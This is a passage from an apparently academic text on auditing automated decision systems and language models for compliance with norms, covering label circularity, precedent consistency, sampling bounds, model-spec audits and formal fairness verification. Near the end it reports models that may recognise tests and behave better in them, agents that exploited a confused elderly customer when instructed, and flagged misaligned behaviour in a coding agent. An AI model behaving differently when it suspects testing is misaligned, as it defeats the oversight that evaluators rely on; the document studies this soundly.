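### Experts, reflection and consistency

One reply to the circularity argument is to bring in independent experts. If the verdict is yes or no, the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the experts are wrong in a share *d*, and their mistakes are independent, then they agree in a share

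*a* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*) + *ed*

of cases. If the experts are wrong 5% of the time and agree with the system on 86% of cases, the system is wrong 10% of the time. So agreement with experts can say something about correctness. However, the calculation breaks down if the experts share the original judges' mistakes, for example because they trained from the same manual. It also needs a figure for the experts' own error rate, and there is no written rule from which to get one.

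Experts can also grade the reasoning behind a verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) scores language models' answers to moral dilemmas against lists of points that a good analysis should cover. When two experts graded a sample of answers, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that experts can apply the criteria fairly consistently, but not that the criteria are right. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared criteria written by philosophers with criteria written by models. When both expressed the same moral point, the same answers met the philosophers' version less often than the models' version, so the scores depend on more than moral content.

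*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) similarly compares people's and models' verdicts and the grounds they give for them. It adds that a model's stated grounds are not evidence of what caused its output.

Another reply is that the standard should be what the judges would say after reflection. Rawls later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", using principles and common judgements to correct each other. He called this reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues tried a simple version, with principles taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement by Delphi as a failure. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, and on about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements were reworded to say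 "should have the right", the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%, so many of the answers counted as failures may describe the world as it is.

This test partly avoids the circularity, because the declaration did not come from the crowdworkers. The researchers also built a later version of the system that combined Delphi's outputs with ten moral principles and searched for the verdict that fitted them best overall. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on the crowdworkers' labels. If the crowdworkers are sometimes wrong, a system that matches their labels less often is not necessarily worse.

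This reply appeals to what people would say after ideal reflection, but nobody has a record of that. A checker can ask judges to reconsider disputed cases, but their revised answers may still conflict.

A consistency test can prove that a model made an error even if the checker doesn't know what the norm requires. If a model prefers option A when A comes first and option B when B comes first, and the order is morally irrelevant, at least one of its answers is wrong. Passing the test proves much less, because a model that always picks the more harmful option would also pass. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore measures changes with order separately from other faults, such as siding with whoever tells the story. According to its subtitle, a form of training in which models rewarded their own moral arguments made them "decisive but pliable". Another of its tests does need correct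 answers, because it compares models' readings of 709 fables with reference morals.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Judges' answers also depend on the question they are asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they took 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people label every item under each of two conditions.

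- In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present. They did not see the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person marked at least one feature.
- In the normative condition, people read the rule and said whether the item violated it. They then marked the features that justified their answer.

The two procedures should logically give the same result, because an item violates the code exactly when it has one of the features, but the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the conditions. The average difference was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. Answers in the descriptive condition usually implied more violations. The conditions differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals that people found hard to agree on.

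The difference between descriptive and normative labels can change a decision. Suppose 12 of 20 people call a dog large, but only 9 of 20 say it breaks a building's rule against large dogs. If the building's managers follow the majority, they will evict the dog if they use the descriptive labels but let it stay if they use the normative ones.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. It remained when people in the descriptive condition knew the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. It made no significant difference whether people were asked about compliance or violation, or whether they gave the verdict before or after the features. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm somebody. A mistaken finding of violation may wrong a person in a way that a mistaken description does not.

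They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels on new items. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often flagged violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell by as much as it would from adding noise to 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. On the comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a much larger model improved it by 2.1%.

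The rules were invented and all the labellers came from one crowdwork website, so the size of the gap may not hold for caseworkers or judges. But whenever a developer both trains and tests a system on descriptive labels, the test will not show a checker that the system is too harsh, because the test labels are too harsh as well. The checker needs to know the exact question the labellers answered, and Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers disclose it. They leave open whether people should judge the facts first and then apply the rule, so their results do not prove that the more lenient labels are correct.

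### What two precedents can force

Courts have long worked with norms that exist partly in decided cases. The philosopher John Horty formalised this practice as a theory of precedential constraint. The theory describes a case by its factors, legally relevant facts that each favour one side. A court may decide a new case either way as long as its decision keeps the whole body of precedent consistent. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) connects this theory to machine-learned classifiers.

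Suppose a benefits agency accepts late claims for "good cause", but nobody has defined the term. Three factors matter. Illness and wrong advice from the agency favour the claimant, and a delay of more than six months counts against her. In one precedent, Ruth was ill and claimed a year late, and the agency accepted her claim. In the other, Tom had received wrong advice and also claimed a year late, but the agency refused his claim.

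Sara was ill, received wrong advice and claimed a year late. The agency must accept her claim because Ruth's case established that illness outweighs a long delay. Everything that favoured Ruth also favours Sara, as does the wrong advice, and nothing counts against Sara that did not count against Ruth. Tom's case does not help the agency because Tom was not ill.

In general, let *A* be the factors for the claimant in an accepted precedent and *B* the factors against. The precedent forces the agency to accept a new claim with factors *A*′ and *B*′ if *A* ⊆ *A*′ and *B*′ ⊆ *B*, meaning that the new claimant has at least as much in her favour and no more against her. A refusal forces further refusals in the same way, with the two sides exchanged. The eight possible claims come out like this:

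| Facts of the claim | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Illness, long delay | Accept (Ruth) |
| Wrong advice, long delay | Refuse (Tom) |
| Illness, wrong advice, long delay | Accept |
| Illness, wrong advice | Accept |
| Illness | Accept |
| Long delay | Refuse |
| Wrong advice | Open |
| None of the three | Open |

A claimant who was not ill, received wrong advice and claimed only a month late could win or lose. Ruth's case does not cover this claimant because it involved illness, and Tom's does not because it involved a longer delay.

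This version, the result model, uses only facts and outcomes. Horty's reason model also uses the reason the court gave. If the agency had decided Sara's case first and accepted it because of her illness alone, it would have to accept Ruth's claim under the reason model. It would not have to under the result model, because Sara's case was also favoured by the wrong advice she received, and Ruth received none.

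### Checking a classifier against precedents

Now suppose a neural network decides the late claims. Whether it respects the precedents depends only on its outputs, so a checker with black-box access can find out by submitting all eight combinations. Of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to accept or refuse the eight combinations, only three are consistent with Ruth's and Tom's cases. If the network refuses Sara's claim, that output alone proves a violation.

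The checker has to look at the open cases together. A network may refuse the claimant with wrong advice and a short delay, or accept the claimant with none of the three factors, but it may not do both, because wrong advice from the agency would then count against the person who received it. Even in open cases, the network must make the same decision for claimants with exactly the same factors.

Liu and colleagues prove that a body of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier fits all of them and satisfies "two-way monotonicity", which means that adding factors for the winning side, or removing factors against it, never changes the outcome. With 30 factors there are about a billion combinations, so a random sample could miss a violation. If the checker has the network's parameters, software can search for one. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*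 (2026), checking that a network is monotone is exactly as hard as certifying that small changes to an input don't alter its output, so the same programs can do both.

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues applied the result model to real and artificial data of the kind used to train classifiers. They allowed numbers as well as yes-or-no factors. For example, if a 30-year-old with five previous offences counts as high-risk, so must a 24-year-old with ten. One data set contains 5,873 records of people assessed for the risk of reoffending by COMPAS, a program widely used in the United States. Only 8% of these records were consistent with the rest.

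A few unusual people caused most of the inconsistency, such as a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend and a 49-year-old woman with none who did. But these labels record whether people later reoffended, which precedent does not govern. The data became fully consistent when the researchers kept only age and previous offences and relabelled it using a simple risk rule. They did not test COMPAS's own scores.

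Their results for the hospital-visit benefit show that correct decisions can fail a consistency check. Only 48.5% of the 99,988 claims were consistent, although all were decided correctly under the six conditions. The theory assumes that each fact always favours the same side, but the effect of distance depends on the type of patient, and neither sex nor type of patient favours a side on its own. When the researchers removed these three facts and simplified the conditions to match, consistency rose to 100%.

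A checker who applied the theory to the original claims would therefore report thousands of violations by a perfect system. Combining the facts into a single factor, "lives at the right distance for this type of patient", would solve the problem with distance, but only someone who knows the rule would think of it. The checker also has to decide whether a migraine counts as illness, which is the problem of open texture again.

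Real precedents can also conflict. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, ask whether a classifier's output is consistent with precedent when the precedents conflict with each other. In their example about trade secrets, one court decided for an owner who had taken security measures but had disclosed the secret to outsiders. Another decided against an owner whose case was stronger, since he had disclosed nothing and the defendant had deceived him. In both cases the product could be reverse-engineered. A new case with all four factors (security measures, disclosure, deception and a reverse-engineerable product) should then be decided both for and against the owner.

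Di Florio and colleagues add the date and the court to each case. If the second decision came later and from a higher court, it overruled the first, and the new owner must lose. Their logic provides a basis for verification software, which they have not built.

### Complying with a body of norms and being right

A system that refuses everyone in Tom's position complies with the agency's precedents. Someone may still think the refusals are wrong, because the agency gave the bad advice. How much compliance and moral correctness can differ depends on what makes a moral judgement correct, which philosophers disagree about.

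Moral realists hold that some actions are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. On this view, Delphi's 92.8% score is evidence that its judgments are correct only if there is separate reason to trust the crowdworkers.

A cultural relativist thinks a judgement is correct relative to a society if it fits that society's norms. On this view, the gap depends only on whether the labels represent that society. Delphi still makes mistakes by this standard. Jiang and colleagues report that it classified eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although people there consider it unclean and offensive.

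Constructivists hold that the correct judgements are those that people would reach by a suitable procedure, such as careful and impartial reflection. On this view, agreement after reflection makes a judgement correct, and is not just evidence that it is correct. Checkers still have to find out what people would agree on.

Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts. On this view, a critic who calls the labels wrong is expressing opposition to them, and can do so consistently, but there may be no error rate to measure. Error theorists believe that moral judgements try to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist. They would say that there are no moral truths for Delphi to get wrong, and that a checker can only compare its judgements with norms people hold.

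An auditor of the late-claims system does not have to choose between these views, since under all of them the agency has precedents and a decision can contradict them. The choice matters more when a company offers a system as a source of moral advice. It also affects what Tom can do if he thinks the precedent itself is unjust. An audit that finds the system consistent with it does not address his objection, so he has to ask a higher tribunal or the legislature to change the precedent.

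## What testing the outputs can establish

An auditor of the late-claims network can learn everything about its outputs by submitting all eight possible claims. The hospital-visit benefit has 52 billion possible claims, so an auditor has to test some of them and draw conclusions about the rest.

### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose a system violates the norm in a share *e* of the cases it meets in use. A case drawn at random from that use shows no violation with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* independent cases all show none with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Because 1 − *e* is never larger than exp(−*e*),

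(1 − *e*)ⁿ ≤ exp(−*en*).

Let *d* be the risk the auditor will accept of passing a system this bad. The right-hand side is at most *d* as soon as

*n* ≥ ln(1/*d*) / *e*.

If she tests that many cases and finds no violation, she can say with confidence 1 − *d* that the violation rate is below *e*. For 95% confidence, *d* is 0.05 and ln(1/*d*) is about 3, so she needs about 3/*e* cases. A rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases, and a rate below one in a million takes about three million. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra cases than lowering the rate does. Going from 95% to 99% increases 3,000 cases to about 4,600.

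The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so three thousand random claims are as informative about a benefit with 52 billion possible claims as about one with a million. This partly answers the complaint that there are too many inputs to try.

The 95% means that if auditors tested many systems with a violation rate of one in a thousand or worse, at most one in twenty of them would pass. It is not the probability that this particular system is fine, which would also depend on how common bad systems are. Output compliance means a violation rate of zero, which a random sample cannot establish. Even at a rate just below one in a thousand, an agency that decides 200,000 claims a year gets almost 200 of them wrong.

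A single violation shows that the system does not comply. The auditor may still want to know how common violations are. If her sample contains one violation, she needs about 4,700 cases to conclude that the rate is below one in a thousand.

Many published tests of language models are too small to reliably detect failure rates this low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313. Zero failures in 520 prompts would establish that the failure rate is below 0.57% for prompts of that kind. The largest test set in that review has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to establish a rate below one in a thousand.

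### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the test cases are drawn independently from the same mix of cases that the system handles in use. Three thousand small variations on ten claims provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent claims. The bound also applies to the mix as a whole, not to each group within it. Suppose one claimant in a hundred is married to an out-patient. A random sample of 3,000 claims would contain about 30 from this group, and finding no violations among those 30 would show only that the group's violation rate is below about 10%. A system that wrongly refused one in fifty of these claimants would still have a better than even chance of showing no violations. An auditor who cares about out-patients' spouses therefore has to draw a separate sample of them.

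A test result holds only if the system does not change after the test. Retraining produces a new decision function, which the old result does not cover. A change in the mix of applicants has a similar effect, even if the function stays the same.

Finally, someone has to judge each case reliably. If the judge misses a share *m* of violations, the auditor needs ln(1/*d*) / (*e*(1 − *m*)) cases, so a judge who misses half of them doubles the number of cases needed. A judge who wrongly condemns 1% of permitted decisions will report about 30 violations in 3,000 decisions by a system that commits none. The auditor can re-examine those 30 by hand, but she can't find missed violations without rechecking decisions the judge passed.

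A short program that applies the six conditions can judge every hospital-visit benefit case correctly. For a norm about "good cause" or fairness, a judge who erred in only one case in a hundred would be very good, but still too unreliable to confirm a violation rate of one in a thousand without further checks.

### Bench-Capon's networks, then and now

Bench-Capon trained his networks on 2,400 invented claims for the hospital-visit benefit and found that they could be about 99% accurate without having learned the rule. Steging and colleagues repeated the study with modern software to see whether this still held. Their networks had one, two or three hidden layers and received the twelve relevant facts and 52 irrelevant numbers about each claimant. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times with fresh data.

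Half of the claims in an ordinary data set were eligible. The researchers built a sixth of the ineligible claims to fail on each of the six conditions and filled in the remaining facts at random. They then tested the networks in four ways:

- on new claims of the same ordinary kind;
- on claims where every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition;
- on claims that met every condition except possibly the one about age and sex;
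- on claims that met every condition except possibly the one about patient type and distance.

The number of hidden layers made only a few points' difference in most tests. Typical accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training data | Ordinary claims | Exactly one failure | Age and sex | Patient and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary claims | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary claims | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
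| 2,400 single-failure claims | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 single-failure claims | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Half of the claims in the patient-distance test were eligible, so a network that approved every claim would score 50%. The networks trained on 2,400 ordinary claims scored no higher. In the 1993 study, Bench-Capon's networks approved all of these claims.

### Why the networks could ignore conditions

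An ineligible claimant in the ordinary data failed 4.1 conditions on average, so a network could usually reach the correct refusal by detecting any one of several failures. In a claim built to fail on age, for example, the other facts are random. The claimant has paid enough contributions with probability 3/16, is the patient's spouse with probability 1/2, is in the country with probability 1/2 and has little enough capital with probability about 3/10. All four conditions hold only about 1.4% of the time, so a network that ignores age would still refuse more than 98% of these claims on some other ground.

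By the same arithmetic, a network that applied those four conditions perfectly and ignored age and distance would score about 99.8% on ordinary claims. Bench-Capon's figure for using only four of the six conditions was 98.95%. By either figure, learning the other two conditions could have improved accuracy very little.

A network with only this gap would score 83% on single-failure claims, because it would approve the third of ineligible claimants who fail only on age or only on distance. The networks trained on 2,400 ordinary claims scored 72%, so they must also have misapplied some of the other conditions. They approved more than half of the single-failure claims they should have refused.

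More data of the same kind helped surprisingly little. With 50,000 ordinary claims, the networks' accuracy on ordinary tests rose to 99.8%, but they still got more than a third of the patient-distance cases wrong. Training on claims that failed only one condition worked much better, because if age is the only thing wrong with a claim, for example, a network has to use age to refuse it.

Even then, networks with high accuracy could make a large mistake. After Bench-Capon trained his networks on single-failure claims, they scored about 98% on claims of that kind, but they treated women as pensioners from about age 45 instead of 60, and men from about 50 instead of 65. In the replication, the networks placed the age limits correctly once they were trained on 50,000 such claims.

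The row of the table that matters to a real agency depends on who applies. People who claim a benefit have probably checked that they roughly qualify, so the ineligible ones may well fail on only one condition. If so, the 99% does not estimate the system's accuracy in use. An auditor who took 3,000 random claims the agency had received would have found the problem quickly, while one who generated claimants with random facts by computer could have missed it.

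### A missing condition in Dutch tort law

The same thing happened with a real rule. Under the Dutch civil code, someone who wrongs another person must repair the damage if certain conditions hold. One condition is imputability, meaning that the act was the person's fault, or that the law or common opinion makes him answerable for it. Steging and colleagues expressed the rule in terms of ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. The rule imposes a duty to repair in 112 of them.

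Networks trained on a sample of 500 cases, about 35% of all possible cases, scored 98–99% on ordinary tests. Steging and colleagues then gave them the 128 cases in which imputability alone decides the outcome. The output should be 1 if the act is imputable and 0 if it is not, but the three-layer networks' average output for non-imputable acts was 0.875. The researchers conclude that the networks made little use of imputability.

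The figures are slightly inconsistent. The researchers also report accuracies of 91–94% on these 128 cases, of which only 16 are not imputable. If the networks got all the others right, they were wrong on about half to three-quarters of the 16, rather than the 87.5% the paper states. A weaker form of the conclusion still holds, since networks that are wrong about a condition about half the time or more have not learned it.

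Ordinary tests could hardly have revealed this, because a network that ignored imputability but applied the rest of the rule perfectly would be right in 1,008 of the 1,024 possible cases, or 98.4%. The networks did much better on unlawfulness. In the 56 cases where that condition alone defeats the duty, their average output was 0.018. The errors on both conditions disappeared when the researchers trained networks on all the possible cases, but they remark that someone who has every case could use a lookup table instead.

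### What a targeted test can find

Steging and colleagues turn this into a general method. A checker first measures the system's ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is high enough. She then asks experts in the field to design test sets in which a single condition decides each case, and compares the system's outputs with the right answers. Steging and colleagues liken the method to unit testing, in which programmers test each part of a program separately.

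Such a test gives the strongest evidence when the system fails it. A network that approves the spouses of both in-patients and out-patients at every distance is not applying the sixth condition, however high its overall accuracy. The checker also learns which condition is missing, which she could not learn directly from a random sample, and the developer can then add training cases that cover it.

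A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The test about age and sex used only ages that are multiples of five. A network that treated women as pensioners from 56 would pass, because it would refuse them at 55 and approve them at 60. Testing every age would catch this error, but the tester has to think of doing so. The tester also has to know the norm's conditions, so the method is hard to use where the norm exists only in past decisions. Scores on a targeted test set also don't measure the error rate in use, so 50 per cent on the patient-distance test does not mean that the agency decides half of its claims wrongly.

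Steging and colleagues say their tests evaluate a system's "rationale", meaning the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. The tests examine the function the network computes. If the network passes a thorough test on capital, its decisions change at £3,000, as the rule requires. System B, which allows women an extra 50 pence, passes the same test on every whole-pound claim. So a targeted test can establish that a system's outputs depend correctly on a condition, but not that the system avoids using forbidden grounds to produce them.

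### Questioning a film recommender

Aler Tubella and colleagues propose organising tests as a dialogue between two programs, an investigator and a suspect. The suspect is a wrapper that runs the opaque system and describes its outputs, so the method needs only black-box access.

Their trial used the film recommender that must give varied suggestions for independent action films directed by women. It went roughly as follows.

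1. The investigator turned the policy into seven topics: films by women, independent films, action films, and every combination of these.
2. For each topic, the suspect ran the recommender on films of that kind and described the variety of each list as high (more than ten genres), medium (six to ten) or low (five or fewer).
3. The investigator marked two descriptions as conflicting if the user was the same and the films were similar but the variety differed.
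4. An acceptance rule decided which properties held consistently enough.

The usual way to handle inconsistent behaviour is to require that the policy hold in a fixed percentage of cases, such as 90%. Aler Tubella and colleagues instead use formal argumentation, a branch of logic for reasoning with conflicting claims. On one standard definition, an acceptable set of descriptions contains no conflicts and conflicts with every description outside it. In the trial, ten descriptions of lists for films by women gave four such sets. Three descriptions had no conflicts, so they were in all four sets. One description of high variety was in only one set, because the lists for four similar films had a different level of variety. An auditor can require a property to appear in every set (sceptical acceptance) or in at least one (credulous acceptance).

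The advantage is a readable record of what the auditor asked and where similar films got different treatment. This suits norms about treating like cases alike better than it suits the recommender's actual policy, which covers every independent action film by a woman. A single list with six genres violates that policy, even if an acceptance rule allows the conflict. The descriptions also misstate the policy slightly, because a list with exactly ten genres satisfies it but counts as medium. And since the method gives no rate, the auditor can't use it to estimate how often the recommender would violate the policy on films she has not asked about.

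### Language models and their developers' specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave. A program can't check a response against an instruction to be "rationally optimistic", and there are too many responses for people to read, so auditors mostly use other language models as judges.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic audit of this kind in *SpecEval*. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for each one kept 20 test prompts written by a language model. A judge model then decided whether each of the audited models' answers adhered to the statement. For the main measure, they used a judge from the same developer as the audited model, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's document according to its developer's own judge. By this measure, Anthropic's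 model adhered on 82% of prompts, OpenAI's on 76% and Google's on 64%.

A score below 100% shows an inconsistency, but the fault may lie in the answer, the judge or the document. OpenAI's document required models to prevent imminent harm but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer, so judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR on someone who needed it. Google's low score may reflect outdated rules. They came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds it unclear whether they still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

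In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). In one prompt, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The correct response is one haiku. Each prompt comes with a note on what counts as compliance. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. To check the notes, the researchers had people label invented responses and compared the labels with the grader's verdicts.

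The third audit is BMMS, in which Rhodes and Singer tested 397 of the obligations they had judged testable. They call it, to their knowledge, the first measurement of leading models against their own developers' specifications, although *SpecEval* came a year earlier. Each obligation has four probes, or test prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and one that puts pressure on the model to break the rule. The overall score is

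1 − (*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ),

where *vᵢ* is the average verdict on obligation *i* (0 for compliant, 0.5 for marginal, 1 for a violation). The weight *wᵢ* is 5 if the document uses a word like "must" and 1.5 if it uses one like "should".

| Audit | Test | Judge | Some results | Latest OpenAI model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2,360 prompts, three documents | A model from the same developer | Anthropic 82%, OpenAI 76%, Google 64% | GPT-4.1 |
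| Guo and Wolfe | 596 prompts, OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-4o 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Rhodes and Singer | 1,588 probes, eleven documents | Claude Opus 4.5 | On the Model Spec: GPT-4o 0.67, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.80 | GPT-5.5 |

None of these scores estimates how often a model violates its specification in use. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday situations and warn that their absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously", because they do not weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. In BMMS, the mix of probes strongly affects some models' scores. GPT-4o scored 0.21 lower on the pressure probes than on the direct requests, while each of the two Claude models scored about the same on both.

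The models are also old, and all of them predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. BMMS used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec in the test, so its failures are weak evidence about whether OpenAI can now train a model to follow the document. Rhodes and Singer therefore also tested GPT-5.5, from April 2026, on a subset of the probes. It violated 31.7% of the Model Spec's strict rules in that subset, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22–23% for the two Claude models, which Anthropic did not train to follow that document.

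### Failures per probe and failures per obligation

GPT-4o failed 58 of the 160 probes (36.2%) on strict rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, and it failed at least one probe on 70.7% of those rules. An operator can use the failure rate per probe to estimate how often such prompts lead to trouble. Checking which rules the model reliably follows requires counting failures per rule, because a model that breaks a strict rule in one situation out of four does not comply with it.

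The figure per obligation, the share of rules with at least one failure, depends on the number of probes per rule. If every probe had failed independently with probability 0.362, 83% of rules would have had at least one failure in four probes (1 − 0.638⁴). The actual share is lower because failures clustered on certain rules. Adding six more probes per rule could only have raised that share or left it unchanged. A figure per obligation is therefore hard to interpret without the number of probes, and auditors cannot compare two such figures based on different numbers of probes.

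The same caution applies to good results. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of 88 probes on the strict rules in Anthropic's constitution. If the probes were independent random cases, that result would put its violation rate below about 3.4%. Even that bound is optimistic, because four probes about one rule are not independent, and it is still far above one in a thousand.

### When the judge changes

Rhodes and Singer had two other judges, from Google and OpenAI, rescore a sample of the models' responses. Scores varied most for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with a difference of 0.22 between the most lenient and the strictest judge. The three judges' rates for GPT-4o's violations of strict rules were 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5% on the same 40 responses.

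The two additional judges ranked the models in the same order, and the original judge's ranking differed only in the order of two models that were 0.02 apart. This agreement is reassuring for a company that wants to pick the most compliant model. It helps a regulator less, because compliance depends on how often a model violates the norm, and even the top-ranked model can violate it too often.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, found similar disagreement on harder cases. They wrote scenarios in which two legitimate values conflict and had three leading models judge OpenAI's models against the Model Spec. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently. The failure rate depended heavily on how the verdicts were combined. In the scenarios where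 OpenAI's models behaved most differently from one another, all five failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to find a problem, and 49.4% if one judge was enough. The scenarios that all five models failed often involved contradictions in the specification, in which case no response could have complied.

A judge may also favour its own answers. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader in OpenAI's test and got the highest score, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. It may be the most compliant of the models, but a second grader would have helped to settle this. Rhodes and Singer looked for the same bias in their Claude judge and found no consistent sign of it.

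The findings also depend on the model that writes the tests. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), what an automated auditor elicits from a model can depend on the background information the auditor has, such as earlier test results.

### Tests that a model can recognise

How the tester sets up the situation can affect the results as much as the judge does. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) put newer models into simulated businesses and gave them tasks that would break EU law, such as exploiting an elderly customer's confusion to sell an expensive package. On average, the models complied in 31% of runs, and in 44% when their instructions also included the text of the law and examples of violations. Judge models' raw verdicts put the share of runs that violated the developer's own usage policy at anywhere from 2% for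 Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. Readers objected that the title was misleading, since the models were following instructions when they broke the law. The figures are evidence of how the models handle conflicting instructions, which do occur in companies, but not of how often they break the law unprompted.

Developers now report on their newer models' adherence themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to Anthropic's constitution. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 adhered better than Sonnet 4.6, but that Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models. This casts doubt on the assumption that test cases resemble real use. If a system can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better in tests, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.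 A network that decides benefit claims cannot make this distinction if the auditor's invented claims look exactly like real ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". One remedy is to test on real work. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent. If the cases were independent and a perfect judge found no violations, a test of that size would put the violation rate below one in 18,000 for tasks of that kind. But GPT-6 Astra did receive flags for serious misaligned behaviour, roughly half as many as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags also depends on the judge, so a checker would need to know how many violations the judge misses.

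## Proving compliance without explaining the decision

Testing a sample of cases can show that violations are rare, but not that there are none. A mathematical proof can sometimes rule them out, even if the person who produces it doesn't know why the system decides as it does.

### A violation that random tests miss

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a tiny model:

score = 2·max(0, *d*) + 0.1·*a*

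In this formula, *d* is the money an applicant has left each month after all payments, in thousands of euros, and *a* is a protected attribute with the value 0 or 1. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 1. The norm requires the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in *a*.

An applicant needs a *d* of at least 0.5 if *a* = 0, but only 0.45 if *a* = 1. Someone with €470 left each month scores 0.94 or 1.04 depending on *a*, so her outcome depends on the protected attribute. The same is true of everyone with at least €450 but less than €500.

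If *d* is spread evenly between 0 and 10, this band covers 0.5% of all pairs. An auditor who tests 100 random pairs will miss it with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every input in a given range. A verifier for the bank's model takes two copies of the formula, gives both the same *d*, and sets *a* to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It then asks whether any *d* makes one copy approve and the other refuse. There are two cases to consider:

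1. If *d* is 0 or less, the scores are 0 and 0.1, and both copies refuse.
2. If *d* is positive, the scores are 2*d* and 2*d* + 0.1. The decisions differ exactly when 2*d* < 1 and 2*d* + 0.1 ≥ 1, which means that *d* is at least 0.45 and less than 0.5.

The verifier therefore reports a violation and gives an example, such as *d* = 0.47, which the auditor can confirm by running the model twice. If the bank deletes the term 0.1·*a*, the second case has no solution, and the two cases together prove that no decision depends on *a*.

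Now suppose the bank keeps the term but rounds *d* to the nearest €100. There are then no possible values between 0.4 and 0.5, so nobody falls in the band, and the verifier proves that the norm holds. The model still adds 0.1 for *a*, just as system B added 50 pence for women. The proof establishes output compliance but doesn't settle process compliance, even though the verifier had all the parameters.

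Kroll and colleagues stress that verification shows only that software matches its specification, which may itself be unlawful or bad policy. A model that used a close proxy for *a* could also pass this check.

### How verifiers handle a neural network

Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and the function max(0, *z*), known as a ReLU. Each ReLU has the same two cases as the bank's model. If the 24 hidden units of the network for the hospital-visit benefit are ReLUs, there are up to 2²⁴ combinations of cases, or about 17 million. Comparing two claimants takes two copies of the network, which raises the maximum to 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. The question is easy to answer within any one combination because the network is linear there, so the difficulty lies in the number of combinations.

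*Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) gives this problem to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints and can rule out many combinations at once. Fairify divides the possible inputs into parts, simplifies the network for each part, and looks for two people who differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions. It returns such a pair or a proof that none exists, unless time runs out first. The solver's task is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. According to *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024), Fairify could certify only networks with up to about 100 neurons.

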